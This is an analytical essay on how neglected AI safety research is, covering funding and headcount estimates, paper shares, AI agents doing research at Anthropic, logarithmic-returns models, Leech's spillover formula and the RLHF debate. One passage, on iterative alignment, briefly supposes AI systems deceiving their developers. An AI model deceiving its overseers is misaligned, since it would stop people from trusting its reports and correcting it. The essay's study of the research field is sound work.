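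Little of this money is available yet, since many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. AI safety is only one of the causes they may choose, and global health and animal charities are also preparing for donations. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection comes from an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who assumed that about $370 billion in charitable assets would pay out 10% a year. If AI safety received a twentieth of that payout, it would roughly match everything Manifund expects for 2026. A fall in the value of AI companies would shrink the payout.

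Total spending on AI is much larger, though estimates are rough. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Cari Tuna, who funds Coefficient Giving with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, spoke of "hundreds of billions of dollars" going into making AI more capable. If that means $200 billion to $900 billion a year, Manifund's $1.85 billion would be 0.2% to 0.9% of it, a ratio of roughly 100 to 500 to one, compared with the 1,000 to one that Effective Thesis cited. Adding government and company spending on safety would lower the ratio further.

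### Why the measures disagree

Safety's share of recent conference papers is roughly 10 to 40 times its share of the money, partly because most large AI companies spend heavily on chips and data centres, both to train models and to serve customers. Serving customers isn't research, so comparing safety grants with total AI spending makes safety's share of research look smaller than it is. Counting conference papers makes it look larger if companies publish some of their safety work but keep their work on better models secret, because the count then leaves out much of the other AI research.

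The 6% figure for computing power avoids both problems, because it compares safety with other research inside the same company and includes unpublished work. It would be the most useful measure if other companies also reported it, over longer periods and using a shared definition. For now, it may be better evidence about Anthropic than about AI research.

Definitions account for other differences. ETO's 2% is not directly comparable with the conference study's 8.3%, because ETO used the broader definition and covered far more papers. Within the conference study, which used the narrower definition, the share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3%, a much steeper rise than the fourfold increase since 2022 that comparing the two studies would suggest.

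The headcount and the paper count also include different people. A professor who publishes one paper a year on tricking chatbots into giving dangerous answers adds to the paper count, but she is in the headcount only if her research group is on the list. The 80,000 Hours rule of counting only intentional effort doesn't settle her case, since her motive may be preventing harm, solving an interesting technical problem, or getting published. Work that helps safety but isn't labelled as safety work appears in none of these totals.

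A foundation can double its commitments within months, but a new organisation needs time to hire people, and they need time to write papers. Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff shortage is the main thing keeping it from doing more. The 2026 jump in funding may therefore take a year or two to show up fully in the other measures.

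### When AI systems do the research

A newer problem with headcounts is that people no longer do all the research. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, AI at least collaborated closely with people. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

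Mint also reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, or between five and six for each of the company's 5,300 employees. An agent isn't equivalent to an employee, and Anthropic calculated the 26% from its own internal records, so neither figure can be directly converted into a number of extra researchers. Still, a list showing 40 safety staff at Anthropic no longer reflects how much safety work the company can do.

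If ten safety researchers each direct agents that do as much work as four more people, the group does the work of 50 people. A newcomer without agents increases the group's effort by 2%, while one with the same agents as everyone else increases it by 10%. Headcount rises by 10% in both cases. A new researcher's contribution may therefore depend heavily on how much computing power she can use, which varies much more than salaries do between a large company and a small university group.

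AI labour changes safety's share of the research effort only if safety gets proportionally more or less of it than other research does. At Anthropic, safety seems to get more. In the July week, it received about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research and development, twice its share of research computing overall. One week is weak evidence, but it suggests that counting only human researchers could miss a growing part of the safety effort.

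AI labour probably helps some parts of safety research more than others. When a problem has a clear measure of success, agents can test an idea and try again, but they get much less feedback when nobody has a good test. Adding the same amount of AI labour to every part of the field would therefore be a mistake.

Spending and computing power include the cost of running AI agents, so they are better measures of current effort than headcounts, although companies publish little about either. The table gives the main results.

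| Measure | Year | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early estimates of people and money | 2010s | Work on AI safety, with no common definition | Fewer than 100 people; under $50 million a year |
| ETO's share of AI articles | 2017–2022 | Broad: includes bias, reliability and explainability | About 2% (30,000 articles) |
| Share of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019 and 2026 | Narrower: misalignment and risks from the most advanced systems | 0.3%, rising to 8.3% |
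| Finke's share of company publications | Up to 2025 | Titles that a language model judged to be about safety | Down at Anthropic, up at OpenAI, slightly up at Google DeepMind |
| People at AI safety organisations | 2022 and 2025 | Full-time equivalents, technical and non-technical | About 400, rising to 1,100 |
| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million; $351 million; over $1 billion expected |
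| Manifund's 13 funders, added together | 2025 and 2026 | AI safety grants, with some double counting | About $570 million; $1.85 billion expected |
| Anthropic's research computing | One week in July 2026 | Computing power that the company assigned to safety | About 6% overall; 12% for AI-driven research |

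## When the narrow question is the right thing to measure

A student deciding whether to work on safety needs to know more than its share of recent conference papers, which is 8.3%. She also needs to know how much of the value lies in safety, and whether her effort would really go there or end up in the rest of the field. A small model can combine these considerations. It is an original illustration, not a published result, and nobody has fitted it to data. It leads to the same rule as the earlier example with 10,000 researchers, where a newcomer's advantage was the question's share of the value divided by its share of the effort, and it makes the rule's assumptions explicit.

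### A field with several parts

Suppose that a field consists of several parts. Part *i* has importance *a*ᵢ and receives effort *x*ᵢ, in researchers, dollars or papers. The value of the whole field's work is the sum, over all the parts, of

*a*ᵢ × ln(*x*ᵢ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns. Doubling the effort on a part always adds 0.69 × *a*ᵢ, whether it means going from 10 researchers to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Strictly, *a*ᵢ combines importance with tractability, because it measures how much good a given percentage increase in effort does. A part that would be wonderful to solve, but where nobody can make progress, has a low *a*ᵢ.

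One more unit of effort on part *i* alone is worth *a*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ, because the slope of the logarithm is 1/*x*ᵢ. If the whole field receives effort *X* and part *i* gets a share *s*ᵢ of it, then *x*ᵢ is *s*ᵢ*X*, and the unit is worth *a*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ*X*).

If we next spread the unit across the field in the usual proportions, part *i* receives a fraction *s*ᵢ of it, which is worth *s*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ*X*), or *a*ᵢ/*X*. The share cancels out because a smaller part gains more per unit but receives proportionally less. The parts add up to *A*/*X*, where *A* is the sum of their importances.

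Dividing the first result by the second gives the advantage of directing the effort:

(*a*ᵢ/*A*) / *s*ᵢ = share of value / share of effort

The narrow measure suits someone who can choose where the effort goes, such as a doctoral student who picks her own topic or a foundation that pays for a particular project. The broad measure, *A*/*X*, suits a legislator who votes for a larger national AI research budget, because she usually has no say over the topics it pays for and so the crowding of the whole field matters.

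### The ratio for AI safety

This calculation assumes that safety holds 40% of the value at stake in AI research. Nobody has measured this, and readers can substitute their own figure. Safety's share of papers at the main machine learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, so the ratio of its share of value to its share of papers fell from about 133 to about 4.8. On this assumption, a researcher free to choose her topic still does nearly five times as much good in safety as she would by joining the field at random, but the advantage has shrunk by a factor of more than 25.

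| Safety's assumed share of the value | Ratio at 0.3% of effort (2019) | Ratio at 8.3% of effort (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 | 0.12 |
| 8.3% | 28 | 1 |
| 20% | 67 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 133 | 4.8 |

Safety is the better choice as long as its share of the value exceeds its share of the effort. Someone who puts its share of the value at 40% should prefer it until it receives 40% of the effort. Someone who puts it at 1% should have preferred safety in 2019 and should now prefer the rest of AI research. It is therefore now necessary to argue about exactly how much is at stake. There was little need to in 2019, because almost anyone who took the risks at all seriously would have preferred safety.

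These ratios count only one year's papers. Counting all papers since 2019, 4.2% of which are about safety, would make the current ratio 9.5. Including papers from before 2019, when safety's share was presumably tiny, would raise it further.

The ratio also compares safety only with other AI research. One more safety paper would have increased the year's output by 11% in 2019 and by 0.1% in 2026, so in this model its value fell by a factor of 111. The ratio fell much less because the conferences grew more than fourfold, which made the average AI paper less valuable too. The larger fall is more relevant to a student choosing between AI safety and malaria.

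Few people fully control where their effort goes. Suppose a tenth of a donor's gift goes to safety and the rest is spent the way the field usually spends money. The gift would have done about 14 times as much good as an undirected one in 2019, but only about 1.4 times as much in 2026. Control over the money therefore matters more now, in that a donor with little of it has lost most of her reason to prefer safety.

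In this model, someone who controlled the whole budget would do the most good by giving each part effort in proportion to its importance, since any other division leaves some part where the next unit would do more good than elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt similarly conjectured that researchers who know how valuable each problem is, but not how hard it is, should work on all of them at once, with resources in proportion to their benefits. Moving safety from 8.3% of a fixed budget to 40% would do as much good as making the entire field 45% larger. That gain is big, but smaller than the ratio of 4.8 might suggest, because the ratio applies only to the next unit of effort and falls as safety receives more.

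### If returns diminish more slowly

All of these figures depend on the assumption that returns are logarithmic, which means that four times as much effort cuts the value of the next unit to a quarter. If marginal value instead fell with the square root of effort, four times as much effort would halve that value.

One more unit in part *i* is now worth *a*ᵢ/√*x*ᵢ. Suppose total effort and total importance both equal 1, and everything outside safety is a single part. With 40% of the importance and 8.3% of the effort, the next unit in safety is worth 0.4/√0.083, or about 1.39. A unit spread in the usual proportions is worth 0.4 × √0.083 + 0.6 × √0.917, or about 0.69. The ratio is about 2.0, down from 4.8. The ratio for 2019 drops from 133 to about 12, and safety breaks even at 31% of the effort rather than 40%.

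There is some reason to take the lower figures seriously. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows roughly with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with the square root of that total in new ones. AI safety is a new field by almost any standard. But Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure that counting first-rate contributors is a good way to measure progress, and neither pattern comes from data on AI.

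Another weakness of the square-root version is that safety's ratio depends on how one divides up the rest of AI research. Splitting the rest into six equal parts would raise the ratio from 2.0 to about 4.0, while under the logarithm it would stay the same. So the 2.0 is mainly useful as a warning that safety's advantage could be less than half what the logarithm implies. Both versions also leave out spillovers between the parts.

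### Where the logarithm comes from

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) makes the best-known argument for the logarithm. It argues that in areas with many disparate problems, returns tend to vary with the logarithm of the resources invested, over a reasonable range. Cotton-Barratt uses "law" loosely, as in Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady exponential rate.

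A simple example shows why returns to research might diminish. Suppose an area has ten problems that take one researcher-year each, ten that take 10 each and ten that take 100 each, all equally valuable. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten problems will take 10 researcher-years in total, the next ten another 100, and the last ten another 1,000. Each later batch brings the same benefit as the one before but takes ten times as much work.

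Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also looked at the opposite extreme, where they put equal effort into every problem at once. He took 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and compared the return on extra effort after 1,000 units of work with the return after 2,000. If returns were logarithmic, it would have halved, but it fell only by a factor of about 1.4. With 200 problems, which cover a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He suspected that the discrepancy was an artefact of his model, in which effort becomes concentrated on the few problems that remain, whereas in practice more work on a field usually leads to more questions.

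There is suggestive evidence from real fields that returns are logarithmic. If they are, and resources grow exponentially, progress should be steady over time. In 1978, Nicholas Rescher argued that science followed this pattern, with first-rate discoveries arriving at a constant rate while resources grew exponentially. Annual US drug approvals have also stayed roughly constant despite rapidly growing spending. Cotton-Barratt derived his prediction from theory before he came across Rescher's work, which counts in the prediction's favor. But he acknowledged that drug approvals could have stayed flat for other reasons. The evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence that those returns are specifically logarithmic.

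The law also requires that the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude, that harder problems not be systematically more or less valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery be worth far more than the next best. Even then, returns may be higher than the law predicts when a field is new, and lower when it is nearly exhausted.

AI safety as a whole might meet these conditions. The 2026 conference study sorted safety papers into 17 subjects, from interpretability to the welfare of AI systems, so the area certainly contains many disparate problems. But some people think almost all the value lies in one achievement, such as a reliable way to align systems far more capable than their developers. If they are right, the law doesn't apply even to the whole area.

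The logarithmic law doesn't automatically apply to a single question, such as how to tell whether a model is deceiving its users, because one question isn't a collection of easy and hard problems whose differences average out. This is a problem for the narrow measure, since the more narrowly someone defines a question, the less the law supports using the logarithm for it.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

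Cotton-Barratt has a separate argument for single problems. He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty *D*, so people get nothing until they have spent *D* on it, and then they solve it completely. If they knew *D*, the returns would jump suddenly at that point. But they usually don't know *D*, and their uncertainty smooths out the returns they should expect.

When people are very unsure how much effort a problem will take, he proposes treating every doubling of effort, within plausible limits, as equally likely to be the one that solves it. As a rough guide, he suggests doing this when no tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 researcher-years, has more than a 30% chance of containing the amount required.

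Take a problem that might need anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. There is then a one-in-three chance that the difficulty lies between 10 and 100, and the same for 100 to 1,000 and for 1,000 to 10,000. (This is slightly more certainty than his guideline allows, but he lets readers loosen the figure.) Researchers have already spent 100 years on the problem without success, which rules out the lowest range. The difficulty must lie between 100 and 10,000, a hundredfold range, and another 100 years of work would cover the first doubling of it. The chance that those years solve the problem is

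ln 2 / ln 100 = 0.69 / 4.61, or about 15%.

The upper limit has little effect on the estimate. If the problem might need as much as a million researcher-years, the estimate falls only to about 7.5%. Doubts about whether the problem has a solution matter more. Suppose that, before anyone started, there was an even chance that no amount of work would solve it. After the 100 years of failure, there is only a 40% chance that it can be solved, and the next 100 years have only about a 6% chance of success.

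To judge how much neglectedness matters, we need to know how the value of one more year of research depends on the years already spent. In the original example, where researchers have already spent 100 years, the next year has about a 0.22% chance of solving the problem. If they had spent 1,000 years without success, the chance would be about 0.043%. Ten times as much past effort makes the next year about a fifth as valuable, rather than a tenth as the simple formula predicts, because the failures also bring researchers closer to the upper limit. An alternative model, which Cotton-Barratt credits to Fallenstein and Mennen, starts from complete ignorance about the scale of the problem and gives exactly a tenth. So there is a fairly good case that past effort reduces the value of further effort on a single problem too.

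These are expected returns, though, and the actual result will look nothing like a logarithmic curve. Most years of work on a hard problem will not solve it, so a funder who judges such research by each year's results could easily stop too early.

The argument also works only for people who know very little about the problem. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on EA Forum, agrees with Cotton-Barratt that tractability differs fairly little between most problems. But one commenter on the post thought that a high school student who had spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without success could reasonably put her chance of solving it in the next 100 hours below 1%, since she would probably have tried every method she knew.

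That seems right, and it applies to researchers too. A century of work is a better sign if it has produced partial results and several promising approaches than if it has produced neither, but the formula treats both cases the same. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) includes a correction factor for whether success is plausible yet. He notes that the factor for sending people to other stars could be low enough to make the problem intractable, however few people work on it.

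### When returns rise before they fall

If no solution is plausible yet, the next researcher may contribute less than later ones. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines a problem of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of routine work, so it takes at least 1,000 units however easy the unknown part is. A commenter on the tractability post made the same point about COVID-19 vaccines. When the disease emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference.

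The logarithmic model fails when effort is zero, because it makes the first researcher on a question infinitely valuable. 80,000 Hours avoids the equivalent problem in its scores by assuming that at least $1 million is already going towards any problem, unless a thorough search shows otherwise. This limits the benefit of being first, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that being first is a disadvantage.

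Saulius Šimčikas argued in *A cause can be too neglected* (2020) that the narrow question is often the right thing to measure. When he looked into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, he at first counted it as an advantage that apparently nobody was working on either. He later saw that it was also a disadvantage, because people who start on a new cause have to build knowledge from nothing, usually in a new organisation where everyone is a beginner, and persuade supporters to care about something they have never heard of. A donor to suicide hotlines avoids these difficulties because experienced organisations already run them.

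Sometimes donors don't even have anyone to fund. Another commenter on the tractability post assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause, and ruled it out because they could find no organisations working on it.

Šimčikas considered this a minor argument against new causes and thought the value of finding out whether they are promising could outweigh it. A reply to his post suggested measuring neglectedness for an investment of a particular size, rather than for one extra dollar. The difference can be large. Suppose that a question needs five people before anyone makes progress, and that after this the value grows with the logarithm of the team's size. A funder who pays for four people gets nothing. Value per person peaks at about fourteen people, where it is about 2.4 times as high as at six, and then falls. A funder with a small budget would do better to join others on one such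 question than to spread the money across several.

*Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) gives evidence on minimum team sizes in practice. It compares the sizes of British university research groups with the grades their work received in a 2008 national assessment. In most subjects, quality rose with size up to a certain point and then levelled off or rose more slowly. In applied mathematics, that point came at about 12 or 13 people. Below that size, each recruit added more to the group's total quality-weighted output than the one before. Kenna and Berche attributed this to collaboration, because the number of possible pairs of colleagues grows much faster than the number of people.

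Kenna and Berche defined a subject's critical mass as half the group size at which this growth slows, and considered smaller groups vulnerable in the long run. They estimated it at two people or fewer in pure mathematics, about six in applied mathematics and about 13 in physics. For computer science, three estimates, of about 6, 16 and 25, fit the data almost equally well. They attributed these to different kinds of computer science with different ways of working, but the data may not be good enough to settle on one number.

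Good groups may also grow because they are good. Kenna and Berche rejected this as the main explanation, arguing that quality would then have kept rising with size. Their argument is plausible but not conclusive, and other studies are less favorable to large groups. *Research groups* found that doubling a group's size less than doubled its papers and citations. This may be because the head of a group contributes more than anyone else, and a larger group still has only one head.

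*Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* (Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 60 studies and found no consistent pattern. Whole universities and institutes seemed to benefit from size more often than they suffered from it, but the evidence on individual laboratories was sparse and mixed. The review recommended that funders decide case by case. It seems reasonable to expect rising returns for the first handful of people on a question, and perhaps for the first dozen or two where the work needs a large team. AI safety as a whole, with well over a thousand people, is far past that stage, but a question within it that only three people study may not be.

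Even those three may be better off than they look, because Kenna and Berche measured the size of research groups, not the number of people working on a particular question. The only person studying a question can still work in a department with thirty other AI researchers, use its computers and ask its members for advice. 80,000 Hours likewise thinks that increasing returns are more likely within organisations than across whole problem areas.

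Being inside a large field can reduce Šimčikas's set-up costs too. When a commenter asked him whether animal campaigners could use their existing skills to help baitfish, he thought their lobbying experience and audience would be useful. Their campaigns against companies probably wouldn't be, because baitfish sellers have few customers who care about animal welfare. Researchers who take up a new question in AI usually have more to build on, since thousands of people already know how to train and test a model. In 2020, another commenter on his post worried that AI research was still at the flat beginning of the curve, because nobody was building anything like a dangerous AI and papers could only inform other papers. Researchers can now run their experiments on highly capable models. The first person to take up a new question still has to find out which approaches fail, usually without a mentor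 who has tried them, but people who join her later can learn from her mistakes.

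## AI research that helps safety without being counted as safety research

The case for judging neglectedness by the narrow question assumes that most work in the broad field contributes nothing to that question. In 2020 Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, challenged this assumption for AI safety in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Low counts of safety researchers, such as the estimate of fewer than 100, had helped convince him that safety was the best thing to work on. He now argued that these were underestimates because they left out academics in neighbouring areas.

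Leech noted that the dedicated safety community, by which he meant independent researchers and the staff of groups such as the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, was small even compared with a single academic subfield. He argued that some work on making AI more capable also makes today's systems safer, and that some work on making today's systems safer will help people control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. If so, a small fraction of academic AI research could match the whole dedicated effort.

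Research on robustness, for example, serves both goals, because an image classifier that fails on slightly noisy photos is less useful and less safe. Academics had also already developed inverse reinforcement learning, a way to infer what someone wants from how they behave, and safety researchers found it useful for thinking about how an AI system could learn human values.

### Leech's formula

Leech wrote the share of academic AI research that helps with long-term safety as

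SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where

- C is the share of AI research that aims to improve capabilities
- S is the share that aims at short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems
- CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps short-term safety
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps long-term safety

The first product, which includes both overlaps, is the contribution of capabilities research. The second, which includes only one, is the contribution of short-term safety research. Multiplying SR by the number of researchers gives a headcount. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI.

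He then applied a discount of 80%, counting a researcher in a neighbouring area as a fifth of one working directly on the problem. He chose a high discount because he wanted a lower bound and knew that many safety researchers were cynical about academia, with its paperwork and pressure to publish quickly. For the same reason, he left out industry, other academic subjects, and advantages of universities such as senior researchers who can train junior ones.

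This example uses invented inputs of 90,000 researchers, C = 90%, CS = 5%, S = 2% and SL = 20%. Capabilities research contributes 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.9%, and short-term safety research contributes 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%. SR is therefore 1.3%, or 1,170 researchers, who count as 234 after the discount. Leech cited a roundup of the dedicated community's work in 2019 that covered about 110 researchers, so on these inputs the uncounted contribution is about twice the counted one.

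Changing only the two overlap terms changes the answer enormously:

| CS | SL | SR | Researchers | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.15% | 131 | 26 |
| 0% | 20% | 0.4% | 360 | 72 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.3% | 1,170 | 234 |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 3,600 | 720 |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 |

The highest result is about 70 times the lowest, and it would be hard to prove either wrong. CS matters because capabilities research is so large that each extra percentage point adds 162 researchers before the discount, if SL stays at 20%. SL matters even more because it multiplies everything, so the total is zero if work on today's systems turns out to be useless for controlling AGI.

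The discount is just as uncertain. One commenter on the post thought that someone who studied a relevant topic without knowing about the danger might do 10% less useful work, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98% less. In the example, the 1,170 researchers would count as anything from 23 to 1,053. Leech was highly confident that academia made a notable contribution, but had low confidence in his particular estimates.

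### How much unfocused work is worth

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replied that alignment probably requires really focused attention, and that people who are trying to do something else will probably not help much with the core problems. He guessed that the dedicated community had produced about 70% of the value. If the example's 110 dedicated researchers produced that share, the other 1,170 produced the remaining 30%, so each contributed on average about 4% as much as a dedicated researcher, a discount of 96% rather than 80%. Shlegeris still thought there was around a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions.

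Shlegeris also pointed out that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, but then named two pieces of dedicated safety work from 2019 alone that he considered more significant. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones he had happened to come across, and that someone who knew more about AI could surely find others. Neither had a systematic review of which research had helped, and Leech agreed that one would be better than counting researchers.

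A commenter who was testing AI systems in hospital radiology clinics thought Leech had missed the larger contribution, which came from companies. Hospitals can't use a system that fails on an unusual scan, so its developers have a strong commercial reason to make it robust, and the commenter argued that every major company deploying such systems had similar problems. But the commenter also believed that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions had very little value for understanding how the models work. Much of it aimed to increase users' trust, often without checking whether that trust was justified.

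Research that isn't counted as safety research may also miss something essential. As another commenter noted, neglecting one approach does little harm if another can replace it, but some parts of safety are probably all necessary. For example, a system that reliably does what its developers intend in the laboratory also has to do so in unfamiliar conditions. If companies solve only the problems that drive customers away, the other problems could remain as neglected as before.

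### Whether spillovers change the ranking

Nearly every field benefits from work outside it. One commenter said it would be odd to deny that animal welfare is neglected just because a huge number of academics study animals, even though some of their research bears on which animals can suffer. This is a fair objection to arguing that AI safety isn't neglected merely because other research helps it, but it doesn't settle whether AI safety gets unusually large benefits from that research.

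Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours similarly argued that spillovers should lower AI safety's priority only if they are larger for safety than for the problems it competes with. He expected them to matter most for causes that appear very small. They therefore probably make AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, but perhaps not relative to a tiny field such as research on which global problems to prioritise.

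Under the logarithmic model, counting this extra work lowers the estimated value of an additional researcher most in small fields. If the example's 234 uncounted researchers are added to the 110 dedicated ones, total effort roughly triples, and the next dedicated researcher does about a third as much good as a count of the dedicated ones alone would imply. Adding the same 234 to a field of 10,000 would lower the value of the next researcher by only about 2%.

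Leech didn't think his argument would change safety's priority. He considered the field, even with the academics included, extremely small compared with investment in AI capabilities and highly neglected relative to its importance. He wanted people to correct their picture of the field and look for useful work elsewhere. Reviewing the post later, he judged that its numbers were wrong but its argument was sound. He also replied to Todd that the absolute amount of outside help matters even if every cause gets the same proportion, because safety researchers need to know whether thousands of capable people are about to join them.

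### Why the overlap is hard to measure

Leech's two overlap terms depend on what counts as safety research, and people disagree about that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three definitions:

- The Safety Conception includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a biased hiring decision or a catastrophe.
- The Catastrophic Conception includes only, or mainly, work on catastrophic harm from future systems.
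- The Engineering Conception includes work that applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. It excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the Safety Conception, partly because small and large harms often have the same cause. For example, the text that developers train a language model on can lead it to produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb. If such connections are common, SL could be fairly high. But using today's results to prevent a future catastrophe also requires that future systems resemble today's in the relevant way, and they say that how plausible this is varies from case to case.

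They also point out that two papers could report similar experiments on current models while only one discusses future systems. Someone who accepts the Catastrophic Conception would then call that one safety research and the other, at best, a spillover, although the experiments are equally informative. Part of the measured overlap therefore depends on how researchers describe their work.

The Safety Conception wouldn't remove the problem, because it defines safety research by its aim. Leech defined it by its effect, as anything that helps solve the problem of controlling AGI. A project can aim to reduce harm and achieve nothing, or reduce harm by accident, so spillovers would still need a separate estimate. The Safety Conception would also make the field far larger, since it includes much of the research on AI ethics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted almost as many ethics papers as safety papers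 for 2025.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed the network of links among more than 6,000 papers and found only fragile connections between safety and ethics. An ethics researcher could therefore solve part of a safety problem without the people working on that problem noticing, in which case the result wouldn't help them.

### Human feedback becomes ordinary practice

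Since Leech wrote, one safety topic, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has become part of how companies build almost every chatbot. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, wanted to get this basic method working so that researchers could move on to harder cases, such as supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge.

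Companies adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because it made their products better. Arb Research, which reviews technical safety work every year, estimated in 2025 that over 500 full-time equivalents at AI companies were working on "iterative alignment", the practice of improving a model by adjusting its outputs, which includes RLHF. A headcount of safety organisations from the same year listed only 85 technical staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, so it presumably left out most of those 500 people.

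Whether these researchers should be counted depends on how well their methods will work on more advanced systems. Arb Research lists the assumptions behind iterative alignment, including that it will be hard for AI systems to deceive their developers without practice, and that training a model to do what people want will also stop it from doing what they don't want. Anyone who doubts these assumptions will apply a large discount to the number of researchers. At Leech's 80% discount, the 500 would count as 100 dedicated researchers, still more than the 85 on the list.

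RLHF also shows how safety research can speed up AI in general. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 post, Christiano defended his work against critics who thought it had done more harm than good by making AI more useful and profitable. He argued that safety researchers should expect to cause only a small part of total progress, since they are few and aren't trying to speed it up.

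A commenter disagreed, estimating that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano thought that easy access and training for conversation mattered more than RLHF, and that developers could have got a similar result by training the model on examples of good dialogue. Once the commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2–5%, and guessed that progress towards AGI would have been one to four weeks slower without its release. The commenter still thought that each dollar of this extra investment would speed up AGI several times as much as the average dollar of AI investment.

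They also disagreed about replaceability. The commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it had done harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner has real effects, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefits. He was right that replaceable work can still matter, but the sooner someone else would have developed RLHF, the less credit he deserves for its safety benefits and the less blame for its harms.

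### When progress makes safety harder

Leech's formula includes only positive spillovers, but general progress can also have negative ones, because more capable systems can do more damage and faster progress leaves less time to prepare. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI develops twice as fast, newer systems replace each generation twice as quickly, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work. A race also gives companies a reason to move people and computing power from safety to capabilities.

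The example includes 81,000 capabilities researchers. If the average one set safety back by just 0.3% of what a dedicated safety researcher achieves in the same time, the damage would cancel the contribution of all 234 uncounted researchers. Nobody has measured this effect. Such damage would make the problem bigger without changing the number of people working on it, so it wouldn't make safety less neglected, as extra researchers do. It could make the next safety researcher more valuable, unless she has too little time left to finish anything useful.

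The same progress gives safety researchers better tools, since AI systems can now do part of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that automation could speed up both capabilities and safety research, but that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, partly because those areas depend more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast took about a week and rests on a very uncertain model, as its author says, so the order of events is more credible than the factor of ten.

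Some safety researchers therefore want to speed up the abilities that safety research needs, such as reasoning about questions that have no answer to check against. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a 2026 post, argues that this could easily backfire because capabilities research needs the same abilities. For example, asking models to think step by step seemed like a harmless trick for getting better answers, but it worked on many kinds of task and led to the reasoning models that companies now sell. The post also says better reasoning probably would not be enough, since people would still need to trust an AI system before handing safety research over to it.

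Even safety research that doesn't improve any model can have a downside. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that when researchers show that AI needs extra safeguards, only cautious companies will add them unless governments require everyone to. Those companies then slow down, and reckless ones get ahead. This is a stronger reason to combine safety research with regulation than to avoid the research, since governments can hardly require safeguards that nobody has shown to be necessary.

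### Whether more capable models are safer

If ordinary AI progress also made models much safer, more capable models should do better on safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues checked this on dozens of models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71% for chat models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking by capability score.

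Models ranked similarly on capability tests and on two common tests of alignment, which measure whether a model gives the kind of answers people prefer. The correlation with capability was 79% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, and 62% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Capability tests correlated with one another at about 68% on average, so these alignment tests were hardly different from capability tests. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing".

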